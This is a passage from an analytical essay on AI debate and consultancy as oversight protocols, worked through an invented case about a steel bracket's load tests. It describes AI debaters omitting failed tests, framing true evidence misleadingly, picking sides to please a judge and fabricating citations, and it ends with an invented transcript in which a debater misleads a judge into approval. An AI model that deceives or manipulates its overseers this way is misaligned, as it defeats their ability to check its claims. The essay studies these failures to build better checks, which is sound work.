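2. **Sincere thesis.** The persuader thinks that the claim is true and that reason supports it. The consultant has read the report and believes the bracket is sound.
3. **Misleading evidence.** The persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim. The consultant knows that the bracket failed one test, but it blames the test rig.
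4. **Deliberate suppression.** The persuader leaves the fact out for fear that it will mislead the listener. The consultant expects the judge to make too much of the failure, so it doesn't mention it.
5. **Innocent expectations.** The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The judge thinks that the consultant is giving a full account.

Persuaders do not have to search their memories for contrary evidence, and they may give more space to the evidence they consider stronger. But putting a failed test in a footnote so that the judge will overlook it still counts as suppression.

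Breakey first argues that people do not consent to rational manipulation, because they normally want to decide on all the evidence they would consider relevant, and the persuader hides some of it. The tactic also depends on secrecy. If the consultant announced that it was leaving out a failed test, the judge would ask to see the test.

He also argues that hiding the test undermines the judge's autonomy. The consultant decides that the judge would reason badly and reasons on the judge's behalf, which fails to respect the judge as a thinker. The judge's belief is also fragile, because learning about the test later could overturn it. And people have a right to run their own lives even when someone else reasons better, so a persuader who controls their beliefs makes their choices less their own.

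This last argument is weaker for a judge who is doing a job. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij holds that it does not apply when people value a true belief only as a means to something else, such as safe medicines. Breakey replies that people also value making up their own minds, but he accepts that jurors and drug researchers may want only the right answer and would agree to limits on what they hear. The bracket's judge is probably in the same position.

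Breakey also points out that the persuader may be wrong, and this point matters more for oversight. If the test rig was working after all, the consultant's silence prevents the judge from discovering the mistake. Overseers want a judge because an AI system can be sincere but mistaken.

The philosopher Stephen John has defended some concealment of this kind. He argues that the public has a false picture of how science works, so openness about normal scientific practice can make people doubt well-supported conclusions about global warming. Breakey answers that such concealment treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that improving someone's beliefs is no better an excuse for deceiving them than any other benefit.

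He allows exceptions. A persuader with little time or space may present only the strongest points, but this excuse doesn't apply in a long discussion. A debater with 750 characters per turn could use it in the first round, but not after spending the third round repeating a test it had already quoted. Persuaders need not mention evidence that the listener already has, and those writing for a general audience need not include every fact that some reader might care about. Adults may choose what to teach young children, and a rare emergency with very high stakes might also justify the tactic.

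### What the judge expects

The condition about innocent expectations can make the same omission wrong in consultancy and permissible in debate. Breakey describes four ways in which a listener may come to expect omissions:

- Someone declares them in advance, as when a court tells jurors that its rules exclude certain evidence.
- The speaker has an advocate's role, like a salesperson.
- The speaker is openly trying to win.
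- The speaker's known expertise makes some topics unlikely. Nobody expects a scientist to bring up conspiracy theories.

A debate judge knows that each side is an advocate trying to win, so a defender who leaves out the failed test does not rationally manipulate the judge. A consultant who leaves out the same test may do so if the judge thinks the consultant is a neutral adviser.

The difference comes from what the judge knows about the speaker, so it does not apply to every consultancy. A judge who knows that the protocol often assigns the consultant a wrong answer has good reason to expect omissions. If the consultant picks its own answer, a judge could more easily mistake an advocate for an adviser. Breakey warns about such ambiguous roles. Someone buying a car from a close friend, for example, may expect more frankness than salespeople usually offer. People used to AI models as helpful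 assistants might make a similar mistake about an AI debater.

Debaters' instructions may also allow tactics that a judge would not expect. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the instructions made winning the primary objective, "not absolute honesty", and encouraged debaters to use the judge's persona to their advantage.

Breakey stresses that an omission can be wrong even if it does not meet one of his conditions. A debater that defends an answer it believes to be false does not meet the sincerity condition, but only because it is trying to convince the judge of something false. Advocates must still avoid lying.

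Expecting omissions is not enough to protect the judge from error. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that readers of recommendation letters know the praise is inflated and adjust for it. To do the same, the bracket's judge must work out how much to discount the defender's evidence.

### Ten tests of the bracket

Suppose the report describes ten independent load tests, of which the bracket passed five and failed five. A sound bracket passes each test two times in three, and an unsound one passes one time in three. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a failure has a ratio of one half. The judge starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Together, the ten results multiply the odds by

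2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1

A judge who saw the whole report would stay at 40%.

If the defender quotes only the five passes and the judge takes them at face value, the odds rise to 2/3 × 32, or about 21 to 1. The judge's credence moves to 57%, 73%, 84%, 91% and then 96%. The judge gives each quoted test the right weight, so someone checking whether each step was proportionate to the evidence would find nothing wrong.

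A more sceptical judge would ask how the defender chose those tests. If the judge knows that there were ten tests and that the defender had room for its best five, the quotations show only that the bracket passed at least five. A sound bracket would do so 92% of the time and an unsound one 21% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 4.3 instead of 32, and the judge should be 74% confident that the bracket is sound. If the defender had room for all ten, the judge could infer that the bracket failed the other five and stay at 40%. If there had been a hundred tests, a defender could almost always find five passes, so quoting them would provide almost no evidence.

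The judge therefore needs to know how many tests there were and how much room the defender had. This fits Milgrom and Roberts' finding, in the economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, well informed about the relevant variables and aware of what the parties want. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker.

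People often lack the necessary scepticism. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer who seldom learns whether an approved bracket held would get little such feedback.

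### What the opponent needs

In a debate, the opponent can reply by citing the failed tests. If the judge takes the evidence at face value, each failed test halves the judge's odds that the claim is true.

| Failed tests the opponent presents | Judge's credence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 40% |

An opponent with room for only three failures brings the judge back to 73%, which corrects less than half of the error.

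The opponent needs access to the same report to correct any of it. Without access, it can warn that the defender is partisan, but it cannot name any failures. It must also be capable enough to find the failures and recognise that they matter. In Elasky and colleagues' work, critics did not help when they were no better than the judge.

The opponent also needs enough space, but giving both sides equal space can create a new error. If the bracket had passed seven tests and failed three, the full record would justify a credence of 91%. But if each debater had room for only three tests, the judge would see three passes and three failures and stay at 40%.

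*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its example, a fifth of the observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the audience to believe the average is high and shows only 9s, while the other wants them to believe it is low and shows only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, the average of those shown is 6.5.

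They solve this by giving each observation its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate who controls that observation withholds it. The first advocate then fills a fifth of its slots and the second fills four-fifths, so the audience sees the right mixture and arrives at 5. If the advocates may use their empty slots for more favourable evidence, the average returns to 6.5.

A character limit has the same weakness as transferable slots, because a debater can use all its space for its best evidence. A protocol could instead reserve a fixed space for each load test. If the bracket had passed seven and failed three, the defender would fill seven spaces and the opponent three. Cao and Sun proved that equal shares work for large bodies of evidence when both sides draw on the same kind. Their scheme also requires someone to list the items in advance.

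Finally, the judge has to weigh the reply. A judge who distrusts the opponent and treats two failures as one ends at 79% even after hearing all five.

AI judges do not always weigh both sides, even when they have all the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims labelled in a fact-checking collection as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting", and their instructions explained when to do so, but they still declared the claim supported or refuted in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases. When Xu asked in a fresh session whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. They had been able to recognise the conflict, but it had not determined their verdicts. If the judge can only name a winner, it has to make this error whenever the evidence is balanced, which is a reason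 to record its credence too.

### The omission check

An omission check is a search for relevant evidence that a debater had and left out. In a zero-sum debate, the opponent has a reason to search, because any evidence that would move the judge helps one side. A third party can therefore concentrate on what the opponent missed or had no room to mention. Consultancy has no opponent, so only the third party searches.

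For the bracket, a third party could proceed as follows:

1. Before reading the debate, the checker lists every load test in the report.
2. The checker marks the tests that the debaters mentioned.
3. The checker shows the judge the missing tests and records how far the judge's credence moves.

Unless the report has a table of tests that software can search, someone has to read it, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose the report has 200 pages and the five failures are on different pages. A checker who reads 20 pages at random, and recognises every failure on them, has a 41% chance of finding at least one. Reading 100 pages raises the chance to 97%. If the report contains only one failure, the chances are 10% and 50%. A checker who has only the transcript would do worse.

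The checker also needs a rule for deciding which omissions matter. A rule that ignores any omission that would move the judge by less than 5 points can fail when there are several small omissions. Adding one failed test to the five passes lowers the judge's credence only from 95.5% to 91.4%, so a checker who considered the five failures one at a time would ignore them all. Adding all five lowers it to 40%, so the judge has to see the missing tests together.

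A harder problem is that no clear line separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The ten load tests clearly bear on whether the bracket will hold. A failed test of an earlier model may also matter if both models use the same alloy. A change of steel supplier, a complaint about the laboratory or a lawsuit over another of the manufacturer's products may matter too. Whether each item matters depends on background knowledge that the judge may lack and experts may dispute. Checkers with longer lists of relevant items will catch more omissions but also accuse more debaters who reasonably thought an item irrelevant. And a debater who mentioned everything could hide the failed tests among trivia.

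An overseer can set a convention for what debaters must disclose, such as every load test, inspection and recorded failure in use. Researchers could then remove known items from debates and measure how often checkers notice that they are missing. The error rate would apply only to those categories, and a debater could still leave out the complaint about the laboratory, which falls outside them.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys to the judge, because the debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

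### Conclusions that the evidence does not establish

True statements can also mislead by suggesting a connection that nobody has shown. If the defender says that factories have used the bracket for ten years and that no customer has reported an accident, the judge may conclude that it has carried its rated load for a decade. But the factories may have used it only for light loads.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 language models on 1,090 rumours from six public events. The models read true fragments that suggested each rumour without establishing it. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The models still accepted more than half when five copies of a model took a majority vote, or when another model reviewed the copies' reports alongside the original fragments. The models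 included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current models may be harder to mislead.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks for direct support. A separate model assesses whether each fragment, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the fragments strongly promote a claim but none establishes it, the monitor issues a warning. When four models were given these warnings and the option of answering "uncertain", the accuracy of their decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

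Some of this gain may come from general caution. Two-thirds of the test cases were rumours, and "uncertain" counted as a correct response to a rumour, so a model that answered "uncertain" every time would have scored 66%. With the monitor's help, the models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on a version with fictional names, where they did best.

The monitor also counts a claim as supported only when a single fragment supports it. It found such support for 38.8% of the control claims, even though they were true. In the bracket debate, it could issue a warning even if the defender truthfully reported that the bracket had passed all ten tests. Together, those results would justify a credence above 99% that the bracket will hold, but no single test establishes this.

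## When a judge may take a debater's word

The engineering report on the bracket has 200 pages, and the judge may have seen a dozen sentences of it by the end of the debate. The judge's beliefs about the rest come from the debaters' testimony.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) cites Paul Grice's remark that when a speaker gives an argument, the audience is supposed to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not because they trust the speaker. Johannes Mahr points out in *Conviction, persuasion and manipulation*, a 2017 blog post for Cognition and Culture, that an argument reduces how far the audience has to trust the speaker but still relies partly on assertions, since someone has to state the premises. How much the judge has to trust a debater depends on the kind of claim.

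| The defender's claim | What quotations from the report can do |
|---|---|
| "The report describes a load test at 95°C." | Establish it |
| "A 'pass' means that the bracket held its full rated load." | Establish it, but only if the report defines the word |
| "Nothing in the remaining pages counts against the bracket." | Refute it, but never establish it |

A protocol can forbid some appeals to trust. In one version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to mark a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, and warned that the solver might cite results that do not exist. The solver could still use facts from an ordinary undergraduate course. Under this rule, a correct answer can lose because the solver a relied on a real theorem without proving it. The rule also can't be applied to the last claim in the table, because the judge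 would have to read all 200 pages to fully verify that they contain no bad news.

### Four views of testimony

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. David Hume argued in 1748 that we have reason to believe what people tell us only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. This view is called reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence. C. A. J. Coady objects that nobody has personally checked enough reports to draw Hume's conclusion, and that most of what we count as confirmation is more testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tentatively suggests that children might be able to check enough, because the first reports they hear are about things that both they and the speaker can see, such as cats and toys. Elizabeth Fricker defends a less demanding version, in which the listener needs grounds for trusting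 this speaker on this occasion but doesn't need grounds for trusting people in general.

A judge who follows Fricker needs to know how reliable the debater is, and may have no record to consult. Any record also has to cover the situation the debater is in. A model that is right 90% of the time when it answers freely is right only half the time about its main claim if a coin toss decides which of two answers it defends. Its assertion that the bracket is sound is equally likely whether or not the bracket is sound, so the assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1. A record of smaller claims would be more useful. Someone with access to the source could count how often the debater describes unquoted passages accurately, although a debater might describe every passage accurately except the one that matters.

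Coady and Tyler Burge hold that listeners don't need such evidence. Burge argues that people may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. One argument for this default entitlement is that words could not have acquired stable meanings unless most statements were true. Sperber and colleagues object that people who trust by default would still need to recognise when to doubt, and so would already have to be on their guard.

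A debate judge has a stronger reason to reject a debater's word, because the judge knows that the debater is partisan. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. You may believe him until you open your eyes and find that he is blindfolded. Learning that a coin toss chose the debater's answer undermines the debater's word in much the same way. Goldman adds that a default entitlement to believe what people say doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because nobody can be entitled to believe both. The judge may still be entitled to believe a debater where neither debater has a stake, such as on what an alloy is.

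Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think both views leave out the relationship between speaker and listener. Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a reason other than evidence to believe it. Hinchman sees telling as an invitation to trust. Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper, whom nobody has assured of anything, seems to have just as good a reason to believe what they overhear.

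On an assurance view, the judge cannot rely on the word of a debater with an assigned side, because the debater does not vouch for its answer, just as an actor playing a doctor does not vouch for the medicine he recommends. A protocol could let debaters mark factual claims they stand behind, and make them forfeit the debate if a checker finds one false. The penalty and the chance of a check would then give the judge some reason to believe the marked claims, but that reason would be ordinary evidence.

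Sperber and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, meaning watchfulness against being misinformed. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide partly because everyone watches the others. People can be vigilant towards the source, by judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, and towards the content, by judging whether the message itself is believable. Their judgment of a speaker can vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, someone who is a good guide to Japanese prints may be less reliable when she is selling one.

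The bracket's defender is probably competent, but it is not benevolent in the relevant sense, since it would argue just as hard for a bad bracket. The judge should therefore concentrate on the content of its argument. But assessing that content takes background knowledge, which a judge who needs a debate usually lacks.

People may also be less vigilant than they need to be. Sperber and colleagues report that even trained observers struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements about invented word meanings, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". If something distracted them from the label, they tended to remember false statements as true. Later experiments did not find this effect when it mattered to the participants that a statement was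 false, as with "Patrick is a good father". A judge has a reason to care which claims are false, but may also be distracted while reading a long technical exchange.

None of the four views lets the judge take the defender's word that the bracket is sound. But the judge can often believe a statement that hurts the speaker's own side. A defender that admits the bracket failed the fourth load test has little reason to have made this up. The judge should believe the admission without trusting the defender more, since a debater can concede a small point to be believed about a large one. A claim that both debaters accept is also fairly safe to believe, unless they share a mistake.

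### When an opponent's silence can replace trust

The defender says the report records no failures at high temperature. The judge cannot confirm this, but the opponent has read the report and would gain by quoting a failure. If the opponent quotes none, the judge has some evidence for the claim that does not depend on the defender's honesty.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the opponent was to expose the claim if it was false. Call this chance d. If the claim is true, there is no failure to quote, so the opponent is certain to produce none. If the claim is false, the opponent produces none with probability 1 − d. The likelihood ratio of its silence is therefore

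1/(1 − d)

The table shows the effect on a judge who starts out 50% confident in the claim.

| Chance that the opponent would expose a false claim | Likelihood ratio of silence | Judge's credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

An opponent's silence is strong evidence only if the opponent has the report, can find the failure and recognise its importance, has room to quote it, and gains by doing so. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. Their debaters were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, but the finding shows that an honest opponent can have the decisive passage and still not use it.

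The opponent also needs a turn to respond after the claim. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* compared debates in which the models took turns with debates in which they spoke simultaneously. When they took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. The researchers point out that the second speaker has an extra opportunity to attack and that nobody can refute its last speech. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round simultaneously to avoid this bias. That treats the two sides equally but leaves both final speeches unanswered. A protocol could forbid new factual claims in the last round or tell the judge to ignore them.

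An opponent's silence is weak evidence that a claim is correct when both debaters may be making the same mistake, or when the claim rests on something the opponent cannot inspect, such as a calculation the defender says it did privately.

Researchers could estimate d by planting false claims in one side's speeches and counting how often the other side quotes the passage that refutes them. They should not count mere denials, because a partisan opponent would deny a damaging claim whether or not it was true. Its denial therefore gives the judge as little evidence as the defender's assertion does.

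### A novice between two experts

Sometimes both debaters quote the report and draw opposite conclusions from it. The judge then faces what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem, in which someone with no usable opinion on a subject has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's case is better than the other's. He lists five possible sources of such reasons.

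| Source of evidence | What an AI debate supplies | How a fluent debater could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | The whole exchange | Answer every objection promptly, whether or not the answer is any good |
| Agreement from other experts | Whatever the debaters report | Cite five metallurgists who all rely on the same analysis |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Nothing, unless the overseer has test results for the model | Write like an experienced engineer |
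| Interests and biases | The knowledge that both sides want to win | Concede small points in order to seem impartial |
| Track record | Nothing, unless someone has kept one | Be accurate wherever the judge can check |

If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same credentials and general track record, and their interests are equally strong. The judge can use these to decide how far to trust the model, but not which copy to believe. For that, the judge has only the arguments and whatever the debaters report about other experts.

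Arguments can help a novice in two ways. The direct way is to understand the premises and see that they support the conclusion. This is often impossible because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The indirect way is to infer from the experts' performance which of them knows more. Suppose the opponent has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the defender offers, and the defender never rebuts the opponent's evidence. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot assess the rebuttals may still reasonably take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that the opponent knows more.

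Goldman is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies. They may show that an expert has already thought the objections through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so fluency does little to help the judge tell a debater who knows the answer from one who does not. A debater can fake a pattern of rebuttals almost as easily as fluency, by giving every objection an answer that sounds like a rebuttal. The judge can pick two or three of these answers and ask for a quotation to support each.

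Agreement among experts is also easy to overrate. Suppose the defender cites two metallurgists, X and Y, who both think that the bracket is sound. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio of their agreement is X's own ratio multiplied by

(chance that Y agrees with X if X is right) / (chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong)

Suppose X's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. If Y endorses 80% of what X says whether it is right or wrong, Y's agreement multiplies that ratio by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and so adds no evidence. If Y instead repeats X's tests, and would endorse a right conclusion 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, the factor is 4 and the combined ratio is 12. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

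In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that experts' opinions can add weight even when they are not independent. He says that Goldman's proof to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Even if Coady is right, the judge needs to know how the cited experts came to agree, and the debater who cites them has no reason to volunteer this.

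To show how interests can distort expert opinion, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone choosing between the two kinds of study should clearly prefer those sponsored by non-profits. In a debate, however, both sides have a stake, so the judge should discount both, which doesn't help the judge choose between them.

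Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He explains that a novice could assess them because a claim that is esoteric at one time can be easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. An overseer could build a similar record for a model by asking it to predict the results of load tests before a laboratory runs them. Jurors usually can't look up an expert witness's record, whereas developers can test a model thousands of times. But the judge has to assess a model that is trying to win a debate, and the record would show only how well it predicts when it is trying to be right.

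### Sincerity as a signal

Some protocols let the debaters choose their answers. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gives reasons to doubt that this restores the assurance lost when sides are assigned. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded, then let the models choose which side to argue.

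When given a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched without a description. A debater's choice of side may therefore reflect what it expects the judge to like rather than what it believes.

All four models were rated more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to include more evidence and examples. The researchers speculate that this resembles human lying, which takes effort and can produce more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI systems.

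The AI judge may have shared many of the debaters' beliefs, which could explain the persuasiveness result even if sincerity had no effect on how the debaters argued. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each argued. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. The study had no human judges, and the researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak.

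Either way, a judge cannot safely use argument quality to tell which debater is sincere. On these results, a judge who assumed that the debater with the clearer and better-evidenced argument was sincere would be wrong more often than right.

Recognising sincerity would be of limited value even if judges could do it. Suppose that two copies of a model debate a question with two possible answers, and that the answer the model believes is right 80% of the time. One copy has to argue against its belief. A judge who picked out the sincere copy 60% of the time, and sided with it, would be right in

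0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of debates. With perfect detection the figure would be 80%, which is what the judge would get by asking the model for its honest answer and accepting it, sincere mistakes included.

### Deferring to a debater

A judge may begin by weighing reasons and end by accepting whatever the more impressive speaker concludes. Terry Price argues that even rational persuasion carries this risk, because the persuader wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion and the listener may reach it by deferring to the persuader's judgement. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies that Price has combined two different problems.

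In what Galley calls blunt deference, the speaker offers reasons without expecting the listener to see why they support the conclusion. In his example, Agnes shows her daughter a mass of research on farming because she hopes it will make her a vegan, and does not much care whether she understands it. In subtle deference, Agnes wants her daughter to appreciate the reasons but refuses to hear any in return. Galley says that only subtle deference is compatible with persuasion, which by definition aims at the listener's understanding. He thinks subtle deference leaves the listener's rational autonomy intact but wrongs her through an "authoritative air", which treats her as someone who can receive reasons but not give them.

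This defence of persuasion doesn't cover a debater whose reward depends only on the verdict. It is in the position of the first Agnes, because it gains as much from a judge who defers as from one who understands. By Galley's definition it is not trying to persuade, so Price's worry about deference applies to it in full. A debater that has to defend its answer to the end also cannot be open to the judge's reasons, even if it replies to them politely.

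Whether a judge is wronged by taking a debater's word depends on the question. Galley thinks deference on factual matters is usually unproblematic, as when someone relies on a botanist about plant chemistry or a petrol station attendant for directions. He is concerned about deference on beliefs that shape who a person is, such as those about morality or which career to choose, because people have an interest in working these out for themselves. He also accepts speaking with an air of authority in some agreed roles, such as those of employer and employee. A judge who defers about a steel bracket has therefore suffered little or no moral wrong, but one who defers on a moral dilemma may have.

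The overseer has a different complaint, which is that a judge who relies on a debater's confident word only repeats the debater's claim. Galley borrows Sarah McGrath's distinction between transparent evidence, which shows why a claim is true, and opaque evidence, which shows only that it is. If an exam asks students to prove a theorem, the fact that the question was set is opaque evidence that the theorem is true, while a proof is transparent evidence. People often do well to rely on opaque evidence from experts who have no stake in the answer, but a debater's confident word is opaque evidence from a partisan.

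### Checking quotations against the source

The most developed way to reduce reliance on a debater's word is to check its quotations. To test how much their 2024 quotation tool contributed, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates in three forms. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The debaters' own words had helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without checked quotations, the researchers note, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

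An overseer could therefore consider letting debaters submit only quotations. This suits questions about a story better than engineering questions about a bracket, because a judge who is not an engineer needs someone to explain the quoted figures. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because human readers find them more natural.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. It would be safer to remove quotations that fail verification before the judge reads the speech, provided that verification seldom rejects genuine ones.

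Since 2024, researchers have extended such checks to more kinds of source. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debaters had to give a web address for each passage they highlighted as evidence. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system in which two sides argue about whether a video is a scam. Software marks a quotation as verified if it appears as one continuous passage in the named source, and a reference to a video frame as verified if that frame exists. These checks establish only where the evidence came from. The judge has to compare what the debaters say about the evidence with the video itself. The judge of the bracket could not check the debaters' claims against the full report.

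Requiring a quotation to match one continuous passage causes false alarms. *GRACE* (2026), which concerns questions about Canadian law, found that a language model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers would accept such a quotation, but a simple search would flag it as fabricated. *GRACE* therefore added a category for quotations whose fragments all appear word for word in the law.

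A rule that lets debaters join separate quotations could let through a deception. Suppose the report says, "The bracket passed visual inspection. It failed at full load." The defender could quote it as "The bracket passed ... at full load", and both fragments would be genuine. A protocol that allows joined quotations should show the judge the omitted words.

If debaters may cite outside works, the checker must also establish that those works exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish a work that does not exist from one its databases did not cover. A language model with web search then checked the 31,980 citations that had failed or could not be verified. The researchers also had to decide what counts as fabricated. They included a real title listed with another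 work's authors, but not a real work cited with the wrong year.

Finally, a passage may be real but not support the debater's claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested a model that estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. The researchers set its threshold to catch 90% of easy mismatches, made by pairing claims with the wrong passages from the same paper. At that threshold, the model caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported. A debater who wants to win will choose passages that seem to support its claims, so its unsupported claims will probably resemble the human-labelled ones. The researchers recommend recalibrating the threshold on realistic errors and keeping expert review where safety depends on the result.

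A quotation check therefore takes little effort and is fairly reliable for confirming that the words are in the report, but it is much less reliable for confirming that they mean what the debater says. Even a perfect check would pass true quotations that a debater had selected to mislead the judge.

### Removing the debater's word

A second check looks at the judge's reasons instead of the debater's sentences. After the verdict, the judge lists the reasons that mattered, marks those that rest only on a debater's word, and says what credence the others would support. Suppose that the judge went from 40% to 90% for these reasons, each of which adds separate evidence:

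| Reason | What it rests on | Likelihood ratio the judge gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bracket passed a load test. | Verified quotation | 3 |
| The alloy has the right certificate. | Verified quotation | 2 |
| No other page records a failure. | The defender's word | 2.25 |

Together the ratios multiply the odds by 13.5, which raises the judge's credence to 90%. Without the third reason, the remaining ratios multiply the odds by 6, and the credence is 80%. If the overseer requires 85% for approval, approving the bracket depends on taking the defender's word for the third reason. If the opponent had a good chance of finding a failure and quoted none, the judge could restore part of that reason's weight and end between 80% and 90%.

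This version takes a few minutes per debate, but it relies on judges to know what influenced them, and people find it hard to set aside something they have already heard.

Another version takes more work but avoids both problems. A third party deletes every claim that rests only on a debater's word, and a new group of judges reads what is left. If the first group approves the bracket far more often than the second, verdicts were depending on the deleted claims. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison between debates with and without arguments, but they removed the debaters' reasoning as well as their unsupported claims. The third party should leave in reasoning that the judge can follow, because its force does not depend on who offers it.

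Either version can produce a false pass when the judge relies on a debater's word for what a quotation means. The judge may list the load test as a verified reason but know only from the defender that a "pass" means holding the full rated load. If "pass" means holding only half that load, the quotation is still genuine, but the ratio of 3 is far too high. So for each quotation, the judge should also ask who explained what it means.

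A strict checker will also delete harmless background, such as the defender's explanation of what an alloy is. Kenton and colleagues' exception for undergraduate mathematics suggests a remedy. Before the debate, an engineer could write two pages of definitions and standard facts without knowing which side will rely on which of them. The judge could accept anything in those pages, and the debaters would have to support any other claim they make.

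## One debate marked by every criterion

An overseer can run several checks on the same debate to see whether the judge had good reason to change their mind. The transcript below is invented. In this version of the bracket case, the 200-page report describes five independent load tests. The bracket passed tests 1 to 3 (page 31) but broke in test 4 (page 88) and test 5 (page 163). Each pass doubles the odds that the bracket is sound, and each failure halves them. The judge starts at 40%, reports a credence after each round and may approve the bracket at 85% or above.

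| Turn | What the debater says | Judge's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender: "From page 31: 'In tests 1, 2 and 3 the bracket held its full rated load and did not bend permanently.' It could carry twice that load." | |
| 2 | Opponent: "The defender left out test 4. From page 88: 'The bracket broke at 90% of its rated load.' And the report never mentions twice the load." | 73% |
| 3 | Defender: "One test went badly. The metallurgist Osei has reviewed the bracket and considers it sound." | |
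| 4 | Opponent: "Did Osei test any brackets, or only read about the tests we have just discussed?" | 80% |
| 5 | Defender: "Osei has studied metal failure for thirty years. Moreover, under quasi-static loading to the nominal limit, specimens 1 to 3 exhibited zero residual plastic strain." | |
| 6 | Opponent: "That does not tell us whether Osei tested anything." | 90% |
| 7 | Defender: "The bracket carries its rated load, which is all the machine needs. Nothing else in the report counts against it." | |
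| 8 | Opponent: "A bracket that broke in one test out of four is not safe." | 90% |

The judge approves the bracket. But the five tests together only double the judge's initial odds, which supports a credence of 57%.

### Running the seven checks

| Check | Who does it, and with what | Result here | Error to watch for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Software, with the report | Pass. Both quotations are genuine. | False pass, when a genuine quotation is selective | Mechanical |
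| Critical questions | A trained annotator, with the transcript | Fail. The defender never explains what Osei relied on. | False alarm over a question that does not matter | Trained annotators |
| Commitments | Software and a third party, with the whole transcript | Fail. The defender drops "twice that load" without saying so. | False pass, when a new claim is weaker but contradicts nothing | Mechanical for logging, annotators for changes of position |
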